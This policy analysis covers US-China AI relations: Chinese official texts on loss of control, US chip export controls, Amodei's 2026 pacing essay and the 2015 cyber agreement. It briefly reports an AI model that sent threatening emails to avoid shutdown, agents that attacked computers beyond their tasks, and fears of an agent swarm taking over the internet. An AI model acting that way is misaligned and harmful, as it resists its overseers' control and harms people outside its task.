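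The proposal to begin with disaster relief can also be read in two ways. It could be practice for harder subjects, as Qing Yuan presents it, or it could let both governments look cooperative while joint risk assessment, which matters much more for loss of control, waits indefinitely. The essay has no timetable, so readers can't tell which reading is right. Chinese negotiators could make this clear by proposing when to take up the harder subjects.

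On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished most of the essay's opening part separately, keeping the warning about human survival and omitting the passage on export controls. The editors were evidently comfortable with the warning, but they may just have wanted a short extract, and they linked to the full essay.

### How much weight the texts can bear

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs allows for a more cautious reading, in which the essay is the journal's own view and doesn't mark a change of policy.

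These views are compatible. Sheehan's point is about where the essay appeared, which does seem to be the main novelty, since a commentary published on the CAC's website after the 2025 framework came out had already linked loss of control to human survival. The cautious reading is about policy, and the essay is poor evidence of a policy change because it contains no new rule, budget or negotiating offer.

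Analysts have to argue over such signals because they can rarely observe the decisions themselves. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, writes that the country has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. Analysts therefore judge a Chinese text by who wrote it, where it appeared and whom it was for.

The author's rank matters because officials repeat what Xi says, as Qing Yuan did. Experts' statements are harder to weigh. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, explains that they seldom contradict Party guidelines in public and sometimes say what they have been told to say. They have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position, and what they say then gives some indication of what they think.

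Knowing the intended audience of a warning helps readers judge whether it is sincere. A warning in English at a diplomatic conference takes little effort and may win goodwill. Logogram doubts that Chinese scientists' warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of those in the essay come from speeches and articles in Chinese that nobody promoted abroad. Binding rules are also a sign of sincerity, since a government that makes its own companies spend money guarding against a danger probably believes in it to some degree.

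Each text has a weakness as evidence. Xi has the highest rank, but he was speaking to foreign guests as well as his own officials. The 2025 framework was mainly for a domestic audience, but it was issued by a standards committee and is not binding. The *Qiushi* essay appeared in a senior Party outlet for Chinese readers, but its byline gave only a name, with no post or institution. Because their weaknesses differ, the texts are more convincing together than any one of them is alone, and it is hard to explain them all as a show for foreigners. They are not independent, however, since officials writing after Xi had good reason to echo him.

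### Scientists and company leaders

Some of China's best-known scientists have been blunter than the officials. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of computing's top prize, the Turing Award, has spoken of the "existential risks" of large language models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that Yao cited a model that tried to avoid shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. Most of the sceptics in Fu's survey worried about other things, such as duplicated investment, lost jobs and exaggerated claims about the technology.

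People who worry about extreme risk do not always support a slowdown. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later argued for stronger defences instead, saying that one should build a better shield rather than blunt the spear. Logogram points out that his academy has produced little safety research.

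Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, believes AI safety should advance as fast as capability. His concern is more credible because his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram shows that his main examples of present danger were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, though the remark sounds like the *Qiushi* warning when taken out of context. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

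Company leaders talk more about building advanced AI than about containing it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most fields. He thinks Chinese companies believe they can build on American laboratories' alignment and security work. If he is right, Chinese companies may do little safety research because they expect others to do it, not because they dismiss the danger.

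jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "a very plain idea". Chinese companies are thus openly working towards the sort of process in which, Qing Yuan fears, AI could develop its own goals.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. The sudden "leap" in the 2025 framework and the "explosion" in *Qiushi* are closer to the American view. The officials may have been describing a worst case or borrowing the vocabulary of Western debates.

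### Whether the texts change the order of threats

China's regulators have officially recognised since 2024 that AI itself might escape control, and Xi has said publicly that governments must prevent it. The frameworks, the speech and the essay therefore rule out the strongest version of the claim about Chinese priorities, that Beijing sees AI as dangerous only in American hands.

The later texts don't undermine the narrower claim that Chinese security officials treat the United States as a more pressing threat than losing control of AI. That claim rests on the writings of Chen and his ministry. None of the later texts comes from the ministry, and none directly compares the two dangers.

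An official could also sincerely regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome and still spend most of the week on the supply of chips, because that problem is more pressing. In the *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan treats the threat to human survival as something that may arise and export controls as something that has already happened several times. The main evidence against the view that chips are the more urgent concern is Qing Yuan's statement that models already show signs of escape. If ministers or Xi begin to repeat that statement, it will look much more like Chinese policy treats loss of control as an immediate problem.

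Chinese leaders may also have less fixed views about AI's future than the American debate suggests. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching general intelligence, while China's leaders assess new evidence without assuming that general intelligence is approaching. If he is right, a serious accident could quickly change their priorities.

Published evidence so far shows that Chinese officials fear both losing control of AI and the threat from the United States, and that the security services put the American threat first. It does not show which comes first for Xi, who outranks Chen and expressed both concerns in consecutive sentences.

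## Why US technology policy and calls to slow AI look like containment to Beijing

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and access to the best American models has also narrowed. In September 2026 the head of an American AI company proposed in a single essay that the world slow AI development and that Washington hold China back. Many Chinese officials and engineers believe that American talk of "safety" is a cover for containment. They have good evidence of containment, since several Americans have openly called it their aim, but much less evidence that the fear of AI is a pretence.

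### Chip export controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said China could use such chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. China's Foreign Ministry replied that Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony.

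Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had already given that reply some support. Three weeks before the controls, he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, a goal that goes well beyond denying China particular weapons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden policy as containment, driven partly by a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain permanent dominance. Fear of very powerful AI therefore helped produce the controls, but the worry was about who would own the technology rather than whether anyone could control it.

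Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened them to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. That December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the far stronger H200, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. He said this would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead. Beijing then reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. The November 2026 tightening closed a different route, through data centres in third countries.

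The H200 sales are awkward for both governments. If the United States wanted to stop Chinese AI above all else, it would not sell China hundreds of thousands of powerful chips. But charging a fee does not make a dangerous chip safer, so a Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that Washington will set aside its security concerns for money. American policy is not the only limit on Chinese companies' chip supply, because Beijing made them ask permission to buy. Chinese regulators also suspect American chips of containing tracking features.

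Washington had been divided over such sales for some time. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, spoke at a conference and measured American success by market share, which favours selling to China. At the same conference, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the lead in chips might be the only advantage the United States had left.

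### Access to models and the charge of copying

Restrictions on models came later than those on chips, and companies imposed some of them. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that in September of that year the company had barred firms with majority owners in China or other restricted regions from using its models, wherever the firms were based. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable 5. Because this suspension covered foreigners in general, it is weaker evidence of a policy against China than the chip rules are. But it gave Chinese companies a reason not to depend on American models, and it fits Chen Yixin's later accusation of technological monopoly.

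The quarrel over copying is about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but American companies object when a competitor breaks their terms by sending a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to build a rival product. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum calling such copying "adversarial", and the administration later threatened sanctions, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The American complaint is that Chinese companies are taking, on an industrial scale, abilities that American companies paid to develop.

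China's Commerce Ministry answered the American government on 9 September 2026. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the ministry said that the charge had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a normal practice, and that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents this statement as a reply to Amodei's essay on slowing AI, but the ministry made it three days before the essay came out.

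The ministry argued both that Chinese companies had not done it and that doing it was not wrong. The second defence is more interesting because the two countries have no agreed rule on when learning from a competitor's product becomes theft.

It is also uncertain how much China gains from copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their makers could not follow the American lead. Following therefore saves them roughly seven months. But following includes reading American blog posts and reusing proven methods, as well as distillation and espionage, so the part that could be called theft must save less than that.

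### The trade truces of 2025

Chinese officials also doubt that American concessions will last. Their best evidence is from the 2025 trade negotiations, when the United States twice introduced new restrictions soon after talks.

The United States and China agreed in Geneva on 12 May 2025 to cut their tariffs for 90 days. A day later, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend AI chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, could break American export rules. Later that month, it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Beijing said these steps undermined the agreement. Washington complained that China was holding up exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States lifted the software restrictions in July, after further talks in London.

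Negotiators met again in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. On 29 September the Commerce Department published its "affiliates rule", which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists. Until then, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and the department said it was closing this loophole. The rule applied to listed companies from every country, but it affected a great many Chinese subsidiaries.

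China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day. China's Commerce Ministry blamed the United States, saying it had imposed one restriction after another in the twenty-odd days since the Madrid talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, rejected this and called the Chinese controls a "power grab" over the world's supply chains. China probably needed more than the ten days since the affiliates rule to prepare a licensing system on that scale, which suggests the controls were not simply a reply to the rule. On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both countries' measures for a year.

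The dates support the Chinese complaint about timing but do not show that Washington broke a promise. In the Geneva joint statement, the United States made commitments about tariffs but none about export controls, and the two governments published no joint text from Madrid. The Commerce Department writes the export rules while the Treasury leads the talks, so poor coordination explains the timing about as well as bad faith.

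Even an honest assurance from an American negotiator may do little to reassure a Chinese counterpart if the American cannot restrain other departments. American officials had defended the affiliates rule as a matter of national security, but in the October bargain they suspended it in exchange for rare earths. That gave Beijing some reason to think the next security rule would be negotiable too.

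### The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due in Washington, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in the Hugging Face incident that July, OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet.

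His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

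Amodei paired this plan with measures against China. He wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Global Times quotes him as writing that doing this well would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

He included the measures in an essay about safety because, he reasoned, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies could spend about six months on safety before they lost the lead. Weakening China's supply of chips would give them longer. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that, if China took the lead, its developers would run the risks that American companies were trying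 to prevent, and if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The two halves of the proposal are therefore consistent from an American point of view, but from Beijing's point of view, China would be giving up some of its own development to provide America's safety margin.

### What the Chinese replies got right

Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial the next day. The newspaper said the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI, protect American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

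The first charge is accurate, and Amodei did not hide it. The comparison was not a Chinese invention either, since The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used the phrase about an earlier essay of his. The charge of exclusion is weaker. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, although his plan mostly treated China as a country to slow down first and negotiate with later. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of cooperation in the plan, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. It also points out that he spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing.

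China Daily's editorial of 14 September called the affair a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it alleged that the three men wanted to blunt China's advance, obtain favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

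There is little public evidence of coordination against China. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, notes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not addressed the proposals about China. They may still privately agree with Amodei on China.

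Trump's reaction is even harder to reconcile with the idea of an American plot. He called the effort to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported. Chinese editorial writers saw the essay as a scheme to hold China back, so at least one side was wrong about whom the slowdown was meant to help. Chinese commentators also sometimes treated the plan as official policy, although the American government didn't write it.

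The Foreign Ministry was milder than the newspapers. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Both newspapers objected to Amodei's motives and the terms he offered China, but neither denied that AI was dangerous. Global Times warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, and China Daily recommended that the two countries cooperate wherever neither could manage the consequences alone, including in the safety dialogue then being planned.

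### Why Chinese readers doubt the fear is sincere

Some Chinese critics saw a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic wanted restrictions because cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, threatened its business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that if a company persuades people its technology will decide the future of civilisation, it becomes "strategic infrastructure" and is worth more. American critics made similar points, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a commercial interest does not show that a warning is insincere, because a company can profit from a warning its leaders believe.

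Chinese doubts about American motives are also partly cultural. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference in Seoul who could hardly believe that Amodei supports export controls simply because he believes democracies should lead in AI. The article argues that political analysts in Beijing expect a coordinated plot and search company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive, so they miss both the sincerity of many Americans and their disagreements with one another.

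Engineers had been more inclined to see American researchers as colleagues, and some have angrily turned against them. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him. Liu does not deny that AI is dangerous, since he also describes an arms race that he feels unable to leave. But he fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and from that standpoint an American proposal to slow down and restrict access looks like exactly what he fears.

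### The American reply, and Beijing's own interest

Defenders of the controls reply that the military threat is real. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. He also testified that export controls and limited capital were restricting the computing power of Chinese laboratories. The chips that train a commercial chatbot can also train a system for guiding drones, and the seller cannot reliably tell how they will be used. A control strong enough to hinder the Chinese military will therefore also hurt Chinese companies with no military ties.

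In May 2026, Anthropic contended that Chinese laboratories had stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so this is partly a complaint about rivals. But ChinaTalk's separate estimate also suggests that Chinese companies would be much further behind if they could not follow American ones.

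These arguments justify some controls, but they don't rule out that the US is also trying to contain China. Amodei wants a wider American lead as well as less theft, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A US official who believes that has a reason to slow all of China's AI, including AI with no military use.

Beijing gains from calling every limit containment. Chinese officials can then turn a dispute about a particular chip or company's conduct into one about China's right to develop. That argument is easier to win, especially among the developing countries that Xi is courting with open models. They can also avoid discussing what their military does with AI. China uses export controls itself, including on rare earths.

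### Telling fear from a bargaining position

A call to slow AI looks more sincere when the person making it accepts a disadvantage without asking China for anything. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay a stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Someone who wanted only to stay ahead of China would probably not give up six weeks. The sacrifice was limited, however. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news.

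American officials could also state how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking this of people in Washington who wanted tighter controls first and a slower pace afterwards, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a stated target, "get ahead first" can justify postponing restraint indefinitely. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might make Beijing think its chance to act was disappearing, and tempt it to act while it still could.

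ChinaTalk's analysis of a slowdown suggests a way to ease Beijing's suspicion. If Chinese labs depend on following American ones, they would have less to follow when the Americans slowed down, and the US lead would shrink less than people expect. The United States could then slow down alone at modest risk. Doing so without adding new controls on China would be much better evidence than another essay that American fears about AI are sincere.

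A serious US offer to relax some chip controls in return for AI limits that both sides could verify would be stronger evidence of American motives, because it would be hard to explain as a pretext for containment. A refusal to make that offer would prove little. Americans who mainly want dominance would refuse, but so might those who sincerely fear both runaway AI and the Chinese military.

China's sincerity also needs testing. Beijing has mostly objected to limits that apply only to China, so its response to a limit that applied equally to both countries would show whether it objects to containment or to limits in general. Its conduct at home also matters. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies had held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC, China's internet regulator, finished its rules, and that China had begun drafting a mandatory safety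 standard for AI agents. The chatbot delay is poor evidence that China worries about losing control of AI, because political content was a large part of what those rules covered. It would be much stronger evidence if a binding standard forced Chinese companies to hold back a capable agent while American chip controls were still in place.

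## What the 2015 cyber agreement promised and left out

American officials doubt Chinese promises partly because they believe China broke a promise about hacking that Xi Jinping made to Barack Obama in September 2015. That promise was narrow, and whether China broke it depends partly on its exact wording.

### How the agreement came about

The American government began discussing Chinese hacking regularly in 2010, and by 2011 American companies and agencies were constantly reporting new break-ins, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). The United States complained mainly about theft from companies. It alleged that hackers backed by the Chinese state had taken business secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars from Western firms, and that Beijing shared them with Chinese competitors (Burke, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for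 a Global Norm*, 2021). Such totals are very rough because stolen designs have no market price.

The two governments began formal talks on cyberspace in 2013. On 19 May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with 31 counts of hacking, economic espionage and related crimes against five companies and a steelworkers' union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* called these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. One officer allegedly stole thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including information about its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade case.

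Beijing said the Americans had fabricated the facts. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman said that China's government and military had never taken part in the cyber theft of trade secrets, accused the United States of large-scale spying on China, and announced the suspension of the two countries' joint Cyber Working Group. But in private interviews in May 2015 for *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a report by the American think tank RAND, Chinese experts and officials rarely bothered to deny economic espionage even as a formality.

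Then, in mid-2015, the breach of the Office of Personnel Management became public. According to The Diplomat, the anger in Washington convinced Chinese officials that the Americans were ready to impose sanctions. Obama had already signed an order in April that let the Treasury freeze the American property of foreign hackers and those who helped them. Large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage were among the hacking it covered.

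At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that the Obama administration was preparing "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Meng Jianzhu, the Party's top security official, then led a delegation in four days of talks with American officials that ended on 12 September. Four days later, Hackett (2015) reported that the sanctions seemed to be on hold. But that same day Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was prepared to take countermeasures.

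### The commitments

Both governments published the results of Xi's visit. The cyber commitments in The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) are almost identical:

- Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and other confidential business information.
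- Each will respond promptly when the other asks for information or help concerning "malicious cyber activities". Each will also help to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and stop harmful activity coming from its territory, as far as its laws and international obligations allow.
- Both will promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace and create a group of senior experts to discuss them.
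- Ministers will hold a dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, starting before the end of 2015.
- A hotline will let officials escalate problems that come up in handling requests for help.

Conventus Law (2015) noted three weeks later that the governments had released nothing more detailed. The text known as the 2015 cyber agreement therefore consists of a few paragraphs in two lists that also cover ivory and tourism.

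The ministers were to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests, not whether either government was stealing secrets, so a country could have done well in these reviews while its agencies kept hacking. The Chinese delegation was to include the Ministry of State Security, and according to some American officials, much of the hacking had already moved to that ministry. The dialogue began on time. Segal reports that at the first meeting, in December 2015, the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help and planned joint exercises for the following spring.

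The leaders made a second pledge about intellectual property, which later arguments often overlook. In The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, both countries "affirm that states should not" misappropriate intellectual property to give their companies an advantage. This covers theft by any method, including bribing an employee, but it is weaker than a promise by each government not to do it.

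### What an accuser must prove

To show that China broke the main pledge, an accuser has to prove three things as well as the break-in itself.

The first is that the government **conducted or knowingly supported** the theft. A government that only fails to catch criminals has not broken the agreement. Obama accepted this at the leaders' joint appearance (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he could not guarantee Americans' behaviour either. The word "knowingly" also lets a government that hires freelance hackers claim it did not know what else they were taking. The text does not settle whether a state-owned company that hires its own hackers counts as the government.

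The accuser must also show that the hackers took **intellectual property**. This is usually the easiest part to prove, because the term includes confidential business information such as prices and negotiating plans. But one victim in the 2014 indictment was the steelworkers' union, and its emails about strategy in trade disputes are hard to describe as either intellectual property or business information.

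The pledge bans theft only when it is done with "the intent of providing competitive advantages." That intent is the hardest thing to prove, because the same stolen file can be useful to both an air force and an aircraft maker.

The 2014 indictment shows what evidence of intent might look like. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole designs for a nuclear plant from Westinghouse while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. The timing suggests who would benefit but does not prove that anyone gave the firm the designs. A stronger allegation is that the officers' military unit assigned one of them to do programming work for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. If true, this directly connects military hackers with a business, a link that outside investigators will seldom be able to find.

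At the news conference, Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". His summary did not include the test of intent, so taken literally it would also rule out stealing the plans of a fighter jet. The published Chinese list does include the test, and it is a better guide to what Beijing agreed to than an interpreted remark.

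### Three test cases

The clearest violation of the main pledge both governments made would be for military hackers to steal the formula for a paint ingredient from an American company and give it to a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. If an employee carried the formula out on a memory stick instead, the theft would not be "cyber-enabled", and only the weaker economic pledge would apply. The main pledge also would not apply if criminals stole the formula and sold it to the manufacturer without the Chinese government's knowledge, although China should still help if the United States asked for an investigation.

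The theft of **government personnel files** from the Office of Personnel Management was political espionage, which the main pledge permits. RAND suggested that the hackers may have wanted the files for recruitment or blackmail. But the promise to answer requests about "malicious cyber activities" covers more than commercial theft, so Washington could arguably ask Beijing for information about a similar breach.

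Plans stolen from a defence contractor are the difficult case. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who sold aviation parts from Canada, is an example from before the agreement. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* describes how American prosecutors charged him in 2014 over a scheme with Chinese military hackers. He later pleaded guilty.

If hackers steal such plans only so that China can build or defeat a weapon, the pledge permits it, even though the victim is a private company. But The Diplomat points out that the manufacturer that builds the weapon will presumably make a profit. It might also use the stolen wing or engine design in a civilian aircraft. The text does not address cases where hackers have both purposes, or where a company finds a commercial use years after a military theft. An American official could reasonably call either case a violation, and a Chinese official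 could reasonably deny it.

This uncertainty affects a large share of the most valuable technology. A New York Times report quoted by China Digital Times (2016) said the difference between commercial and national security secrets is often blurry, as with the design of a satellite or a ship. Advanced chips and AI software raise the same problem.

### Why Washington left out political espionage, and why China agreed

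The United States spies on foreign governments and had no wish to stop. It also collects economic information. The Diplomat lists the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the World Bank among the reported targets of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency. Washington said it used this information for national security. James Clapper, the intelligence director, said American agencies did not steal trade secrets for American companies or give them intelligence to increase their profits. If he was right, the United States could agree to ban commercial theft without giving up much, which would not have been true of a ban on all espionage.

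China had previously rejected this distinction, arguing that anything that strengthened its economy also served national security. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, says the pledge appeared to be the first sign that China accepted the American position.

The threat of sanctions best explains the timing. Meng's talks came within two weeks of the press leaks, and Xi needed a successful state visit. One senior Chinese contact had told the RAND researchers that China would not let a single issue obstruct the broader relationship. The researchers concluded that their Chinese contacts saw cyber talks mainly as a way to calm American irritation.

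The pledge was also easy for Beijing to make. The Foreign Ministry had said in 2014 that China never stole trade secrets by hacking, so Xi could make the promise without admitting to any past theft. Burke adds that the promise may have suited Xi's existing plans to root out corruption in the military and make Chinese hacking more sophisticated and less conspicuous.

The wording also left China room to keep its old view. Xi's doctrine of holistic national security includes the economy, so an official who follows it could sign the pledge and still think that stealing a turbine design to reduce China's dependence on foreigners is permitted espionage. No direct evidence shows that Chinese negotiators reasoned this way, but neither president publicly explained where he drew the line between permitted espionage and prohibited theft. Burke notes that American officials also blurred that line during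 Trump's first term, when they began to treat economic security as national security.

### What was missing

The agreement has no verification system. Neither government gained the right to inspect the other's hacking units, and they named no neutral body to examine the evidence. The RAND interviews suggest why verification would have been hard to negotiate. When the researchers proposed a different deal, in which neither country would attack the other's critical infrastructure, their contacts were receptive until the discussion turned to attribution. The Americans believed they could catch China cheating, but the Chinese did not believe they could catch the United States and feared that any agreement would put them at a disadvantage.

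Even an accuser with good evidence may be unwilling to show it. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that the US government might not want to publish its evidence because that could compromise intelligence sources. China can then dismiss the accusation as unsupported, and outsiders struggle to tell who is right.

The governments did not define a breach either. They did not say whether one theft by a disobedient officer would count, or whether a company could keep using secrets hackers had stolen before the pledge. They also did not say how long the pledge would last. Burke thinks Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Trump took office.

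The agreement set no penalty for breaking it. Obama said he could still impose sanctions for past or future thefts on individuals and organisations, but not on governments. The United States would therefore make the accusations, judge them and enforce the penalties itself. When a reporter asked Xi whether China would respond with sanctions of its own, he did not answer directly, but asked the Americans to raise their concerns through existing channels.

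The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argued in September 2026 that the United States should not rely on Chinese promises about AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". In the 2015 cyber agreement, Obama had accepted a Chinese promise without agreed verification. But the United States was giving up only what it said it did not do anyway, so signing would not have left it worse off if China broke the promise. A country that slowed its AI development while its rival secretly continued would lose much more.

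### The G20 statement and other pledges

The United States had not proposed a ban on commercial cyber espionage for the 2015 report of the UN's expert group on cyberspace, probably because it expected China and Russia to block one. The deal with Xi made wider agreement much easier. In November 2015, at a summit in Antalya, Turkey, the G20 group of large economies declared that no country should "conduct or support" such theft. The declaration kept most of the wording of the US–China deal, including the test of intent, but dropped "knowingly". On paper, that makes it harder for a government to claim it did not know what its hackers were doing.

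China also made separate pledges to American allies. Segal reports that it reached a similar agreement with Britain in 2015 and that Germany expected to sign one the following year. Australia obtained a parallel commitment in April 2017, according to CNAS (2018), an American think tank. CNAS also warned that ambiguities in the original norm made violations hard to demonstrate. The later pledges gave more governments grounds to complain about Chinese hacking, but Australia, for example, would still have to show what the hackers intended.

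## Did China break the 2015 agreement?

Since 2018 the American government has said that China broke its promise not to steal business secrets by hacking. That is probably true, but the public evidence is patchier than American officials suggest. Most of the well-known cases offer strong evidence on one part of the pledge and weak evidence on another, and one of the best-documented thefts ended before Xi made the promise.

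### The first nine months

On 19 October 2015 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American companies. Menn (2015), in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, counted at least seven targets, including five technology companies and two drug makers. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after Obama and Xi announced the agreement. CrowdStrike inferred that the hackers had a commercial purpose because the targets seemed more useful to competitors than to spies.

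Critics soon pointed out that this proved little. Carr (2015), in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, quoted CrowdStrike's statement that it had stopped the intruders before they took any customer data. Without a theft, these attempts did not in themselves breach the pledge, though they suggest that somebody meant to breach it. The headline of emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) makes a similar objection about economic espionage. CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, told eWEEK (2015) that the company had no specific information about the chain of command behind the hackers.

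CrowdStrike showed that hackers it had long associated with the Chinese state were still active and using the same infrastructure as before, but not that Beijing had told them to continue. Three weeks was also a short time in which to judge compliance. Lance James, a security adviser, told eWEEK that a sudden halt would have embarrassed China by implying that the government had controlled the hackers all along.

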